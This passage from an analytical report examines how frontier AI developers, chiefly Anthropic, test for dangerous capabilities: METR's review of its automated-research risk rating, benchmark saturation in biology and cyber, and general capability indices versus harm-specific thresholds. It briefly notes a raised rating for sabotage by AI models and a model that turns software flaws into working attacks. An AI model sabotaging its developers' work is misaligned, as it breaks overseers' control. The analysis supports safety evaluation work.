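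METR also questioned the choice of domain. Anthropic had assumed that AI would automate AI research before it automated other dangerous fields, so a model that couldn't automate AI research couldn't automate the others. METR thought this was likely but wanted an argument for it, such as a comparison of AI with experts in each field. This assumption is the weakest step in a rule-out test. If a model could transform weapons research while remaining mediocre at AI research, tests of AI research would not detect the danger.

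The reviewers added that AI could be dangerous before it completely replaced anyone, because progress might still accelerate dramatically if AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction. The reviewers accepted the "very low" rating because of evidence from outside the report. METR had tested the model, and months of public use had produced no credible sign that it was automating a dangerous field.

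METR's reviewers didn't look into whether AI research gives a good early warning of risks from biology or cyberattacks, because they lacked the expertise. The review was also limited by Anthropic's right to veto its publication, though Anthropic removed nothing.

### The August report

Anthropic's next risk report, in August 2026, covered Model 2, an unreleased model that the company used heavily for its own work. Anthropic again concluded that AI hadn't doubled the pace of progress, but it was less confident than before. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

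The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the "low" risk from automated research as unchanged, but the summary table in February's report lists it as "very low".

The August report also included a new test, CoBench, in which a model must find the root cause of technical problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary, says that Mythos 5, the strongest model Anthropic had already released, scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its researchers would score about 85%, so Model 2 closed more than a third of the gap between Mythos 5 and that level. On Anthropic's version of the capability index, though, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which is about a month of ordinary progress.

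In his commentary, Zvi Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work without bothering to give it many general skills. If so, a company could get much closer to automating its research while its general index hardly moved. This would be a serious problem because, since April, Anthropic (2026) has defined the doubling in terms of "aggregate AI capabilities", and explicitly not researchers' productivity. However, the evidence comes from only one model and one test, and finding the cause of a known problem is only part of research.

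Anthropic also began to address METR's question about other fields. According to Mowshowitz, it looked at areas including robotics, biotechnology, energy and semiconductors, and mostly found little acceleration so far. The robotics estimate, a gain of about 10%, came from a single interview. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September, it still rated the risk from automated research as low and reported that METR's tests were consistent with that rating.

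Doubling the pace of progress would also be an early stage of the acceleration Anthropic fears most. If effective computing normally grows ninefold per year, doubling the pace would fit two years' growth into one, an 81-fold increase. The August report describes the most acute danger as an increase of between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year. Setting the threshold so far below that danger leaves room for measurement errors, but only if people respond to ambiguous measurements.

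### Biology has the same problem

Many tasks in tests of dangerous biology also no longer distinguish one generation of models from the next. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found this using item response theory in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a study from the research institute RAND. Models' recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers have linked, in theory, to real-world risks.

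An average score can hide gains on the tasks that matter for safety. Suppose a benchmark has 80 easy tasks, which every recent model gets right, and 20 hard ones, which are the ones that matter for safety. If an old model solves 2 of the hard tasks and a new one solves 10, the score rises from 82% to 90%. That looks like modest progress on a benchmark that is nearly solved, but the new model solves five times as many of the hard tasks. Looking at each task separately reveals the gain, provided that the tasks people believe are dangerous really are.

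Mythos Preview's biology results show that a model can outscore experts on a test and still give limited help with planning laboratory work. On virology questions that include images, it scored 0.574, while the average expert scored 0.221. Anthropic also gave biologists with PhDs up to 16 hours to plan a difficult, previously published laboratory procedure. Plans made with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors out of a possible 18, compared with 6.6 for plans made with Claude Opus 4.6. Neither average was below 1.8, the level Anthropic had decided to treat as notable, and nobody produced a complete plan.

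A trial like this is better evidence than a quiz because the task is closer to the harm and people can still fail it. But it is slow and expensive, and only 12 people used Mythos Preview. Someone with a perfect plan would also still have to do the laboratory work, which is difficult even for experts.

Anthropic couldn't be confident whether the model crossed its threshold for known weapons, so it applied strong safeguards anyway. It also lacked a working test to rule out the AI research threshold, but there it relied on staff judgement to conclude that the model hadn't crossed it. OpenAI was cautious about cyberattacks in August, slowing the release of Astra because it couldn't rule out "critical" abilities, according to Axios. A company's response to inconclusive tests can therefore matter more than the tests themselves. Anthropic may have treated the two domains differently because of cost,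 since filtering questions about weapons is much cheaper than the security and monitoring it plans for automated research.

### Missing a danger, or misreading an index

A developer that tests for only a few dangers may miss one in another domain. Anthropic came close to this with Mythos Preview, which could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and turn them into working attacks. The company kept the model from general release largely for that reason, but its safety policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, and Anthropic wrote that the decision did "not stem from" the policy's requirements.

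The usual cyber tests weren't much help either. Mythos Preview solved every challenge that Anthropic ran from Cybench, a standard benchmark, so the score couldn't measure how far the model's abilities exceeded the benchmark. Anthropic learned that by trying the model on real software. This was sensible, but the company's list of thresholds wouldn't have made a less careful company do the same. In August, the list still left out cyberattacks. Mowshowitz understands Anthropic's reason, that cyberattacks aren't catastrophic enough on their own, but finds the omission odd. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company nevertheless raised its rating for a different danger, sabotage by AI, because of recent cybersecurity incidents.

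A broad index creates a different problem, because its composition can decide whether safeguards apply. Suppose models used to gain 10 points a year in every domain, and now gain 25 in code and still 10 in everything else. If code makes up a share w of the index, the index now grows by 10 + 15w points a year, and the ratio of the new slope to the old is

1 + 1.5w.

With half the weight on code, the ratio is 1.75, which is short of a doubling, but with 70% on code it is 2.05 and the company crosses the threshold. Whoever chooses the benchmarks could push the company over the threshold by adding coding tests, or keep it below by adding tests of medicine and law, without any change to the models. This can happen without cheating, because the available benchmarks already lean towards code.

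Missing a real danger is usually worse than raising a false alarm. If safeguards do 1 unit of harm and an unguarded dangerous model would do 100, the safeguards are worthwhile whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1%. A survey that can't distinguish 1% from 49% is nearly useless for this decision. But false alarms also deprive defenders of tools they could use, and a company that repeatedly restricts models that turn out to be harmless will face pressure to loosen its rules.

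### Do thresholds need generality?

Tying every threshold to a specific harm is one way to avoid the argument about indices. A government worried about a new pathogen needs to know whether a model helps people make one, and the model's ability to write poetry or run an office is irrelevant. Specific thresholds also make it clear what to test. Experts can list the steps that lead to the harm, check which steps AI makes easier, and place safeguards there. The weapons thresholds already work this way, and the biology trial shows that such tests can stay informative after models score near the maximum on quizzes.

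A safety threshold based on a list of harms covers only the harms its writers thought of. Anthropic's list left out the danger that mattered most in April 2026. If a general factor makes abilities rise together, a model that suddenly improves on many tests has probably gained some dangerous abilities too, including ones nobody has listed. Anthropic's index began rising faster at Mythos Preview, so a rule requiring wider testing after any sudden jump would have triggered that testing.

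The threshold for automated research is also hard to define without generality. Anthropic expects that AI would need either "very broad capabilities" or extreme ability in a few central areas to accelerate progress dramatically. Supporters of specific thresholds can answer that the threshold should be based on direct measurements of research progress, such as how much computing it takes to reach a given level of performance. METR similarly suggested that Anthropic track algorithmic efficiency. Direct measurement seems better than inferring the speed of research from hundreds of benchmarks that mostly measure something else.

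A company can use the two approaches for different purposes. It can use a general index to decide when to look for new dangers, since a false alarm then leads only to some extra testing. Decisions about safeguards should depend on specific evidence, because the index can't show which safeguards a model needs. The index also shouldn't be the only trigger for testing, since Model 2's score barely rose even though the model had improved a great deal at one kind of research work.

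Developers could use models they already have to test how well the index warns of dangerous abilities. They would list those abilities, including some that no framework tracks, and test every major model since 2023 on each. If sudden gains in those abilities nearly always came with a jump in the index, a general measure would belong in the frameworks. If they often came without one, companies would need separate tests for each danger and a much better way to find the dangers they had missed. The same results would answer METR's question about whether AI research comes first. To keep the comparison fair, developers would have to fix the benchmarks and breakpoints in advance and publish the slope under several mixes of domains.
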